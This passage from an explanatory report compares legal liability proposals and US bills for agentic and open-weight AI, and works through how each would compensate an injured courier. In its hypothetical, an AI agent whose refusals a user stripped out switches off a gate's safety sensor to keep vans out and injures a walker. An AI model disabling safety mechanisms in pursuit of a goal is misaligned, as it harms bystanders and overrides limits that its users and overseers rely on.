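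*Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems*, by Marcel Osmond of Queen Mary University of London, makes a broader proposal based partly on a safety audit of OpenClaw. It combines strict liability for highly capable agents with compulsory logs of their actions. It also includes a safe harbour for deployers that adopt an approved form of governance, and capital requirements modelled on banking rules, which make banks keep more money in reserve when they take more risk. Capital requirements might suit companies that run agents for customers, but they would effectively ban volunteers from publishing a framework.

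Singhal (2026) proposes in *The Conscience Fallacy* that a closed developer should have to prove that its model did not cause a reported harm. If the developer had registered its training practices and how it runs its models with a public authority, the authority would instead assess the developer against a recognised standard. If "closed" meant keeping the weights private, this rule would give developers more reason to publish them. Singhal seems more concerned with secret practices, so a company that published its weights but hid its training data might also count as closed. Under either definition, developers would need detailed records to disprove false reports, which would encourage them to keep more of their users' data.

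Other proposals divide responsibility. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. *The Open-Weight Paradox* discusses liability for cloud providers, commercial distributors and companies that offer fine-tuning. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts divide the blame by mapping how each party's decisions led to the harm, then examining the AI system's goals, predictive ability and safeguards.

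Whichever liability rule applies, someone must be able to pay for the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability for deployers would discourage people from using agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Legislators could make insurance compulsory, as most countries do for drivers, but insurers still lack good data to price it. Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without determining blame. It would do little to encourage care unless contributions to the fund were higher for riskier agents.

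| Proposal | Who pays | For what | What the injured person must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Frontier developers | Harm from highly capable models | That the model caused the harm |
| Osmond's framework | Apparently deployers, unless the safe harbour protects them | Harm from highly capable agents | That the agent caused the harm |
| Singhal's burden of proof | Closed developers that have not registered | Any reported harm they cannot disprove | Very little |
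| Shared duties | Developers, modifiers, hosts and deployers | Harm to which their choices contributed | Whose choices contributed |
| Compulsory insurance | Deployers' insurers | Harm up to the policy's limit | Whatever the liability rule requires |
| No-fault compensation | A fund | Harm from agents | That an agent caused the harm |
| Ball's safe harbour | The person who misused the model | Misuse | That person's wrongdoing |

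### Bills that would change developers' liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025, would make it easier to sue developers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm.

The bill mostly does not impose strict liability. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* explains that a claimant could win by proving that the developer designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express warranty or sold a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. The last ground may not cover model weights released for free, because it refers to selling, but a claim of careless design does not seem to require a sale. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg says people could also sue over harm that occurred before the bill became law.

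Longterm Wiki's *S.2937* still lists the bill as proposed, after its referral to the Judiciary Committee. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have taken a public position on it.

Several more proposals followed the Hugging Face attack. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could help people like the photographer, who have no contract with the developer.

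Senators have also discussed a general duty of care for AI developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. The draft could therefore give developers more duties while removing some state laws that people might use against them.

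None of these proposals has become law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing new bills that cover company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

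OpenAI and Anthropic have disagreed most openly about an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would protect frontier developers from lawsuits over "critical harms". Fortune (2026) describes these as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and must have published safety, security and transparency reports. The bill covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026).

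OpenAI supported SB 3444, but Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and backed a rival bill that would require incident reports and outside audits. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI project, gave SB 3444 only a slim chance of passing. Illinois lawmakers were still considering both bills in May, according to Hoodline (2026).

SB 3444 would remove liability for the largest disasters but not for ordinary accidents. A developer could still have to compensate one injured person, but might owe nothing if the same fault injured a hundred. Damages from such a disaster could bankrupt even a large company, which may explain why OpenAI wants the protection. But the protection would also give developers less financial reason to prevent these disasters.

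In June, Anthropic wrote that complying with a federal safety law should not give developers immunity or a safe harbour, and that people should keep their right to sue under state law. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that four months later, the leak of Anthropic's own proposal for a federal AI bill put the company on the defensive. People had long seen Anthropic as the frontier developer that promoted safety.

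### One injury under three proposals

Suppose a large company publishes an open-weight model, and an anonymous user removes its refusals and uploads the altered copy. A homeowner runs this copy in a non-profit's free framework, which runs commands without requiring approval. The homeowner connects the agent to an electric driveway gate and tells it to keep delivery vans out.

The agent turns off the gate's safety sensor and closes the gate on a courier who is walking through. The courier's medical bills and lost wages total $80,000. The homeowner has $20,000 in savings and no insurance that covers the accident. When experts later give the original model the same task, it refuses to turn off the sensor.

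Under strict liability for frontier developers, the courier could sue the company without proving the company was careless, if the model was capable enough for the law to cover it. The company might argue that the alteration caused the injury, but if the court rejected this argument, the courier would recover the full $80,000.

The company could have done little to prevent the accident except keep the weights private. If altered copies of its model caused 50 such injuries a year, it would owe $4 million, which a large company could treat as a cost of publishing. The same bill would ruin a small team, so unless strict liability exempted small teams, only large companies could afford to release open models.

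With shared duties, a court might divide the blame like this:

| Party | Share of the blame | Amount owed | Amount the courier can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | 50% | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Anonymous modifier | 30% | $24,000 | $0 |
| Framework's non-profit | 10% | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Model company | 10% | $8,000 | $8,000 |

If each party owed only its own share, the courier would get $36,000. Some American states let an injured person collect the whole loss from any responsible party in at least some cases. The courier could then recover everything, but the company might pay $52,000 despite bearing only a tenth of the blame. This rule would affect the courier far more than small changes in each party's share of the blame would.

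Compulsory insurance would pay the full $80,000 if the homeowner had bought it and the policy covered that much. The courier could probably easily prove that the homeowner was careless. Insurers could charge more for agents that control machinery without approval, which would encourage care without making free software developers pay.

But people could easily run a free agent at home without insurance, because they don't have to register it as they would a car. Many countries have funds that compensate people injured by uninsured drivers, and a similar fund could cover harm caused by uninsured agents. Companies that profit from open models could help pay for it.

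Under any of these rules, the courier would still need evidence of what the agent did. The framework's logs are on the homeowner's computer, and restarting it may have erased them. The gate's records might show only that somebody turned off the sensor. The compulsory logs that Osmond proposes would help only if the homeowner could not delete them.
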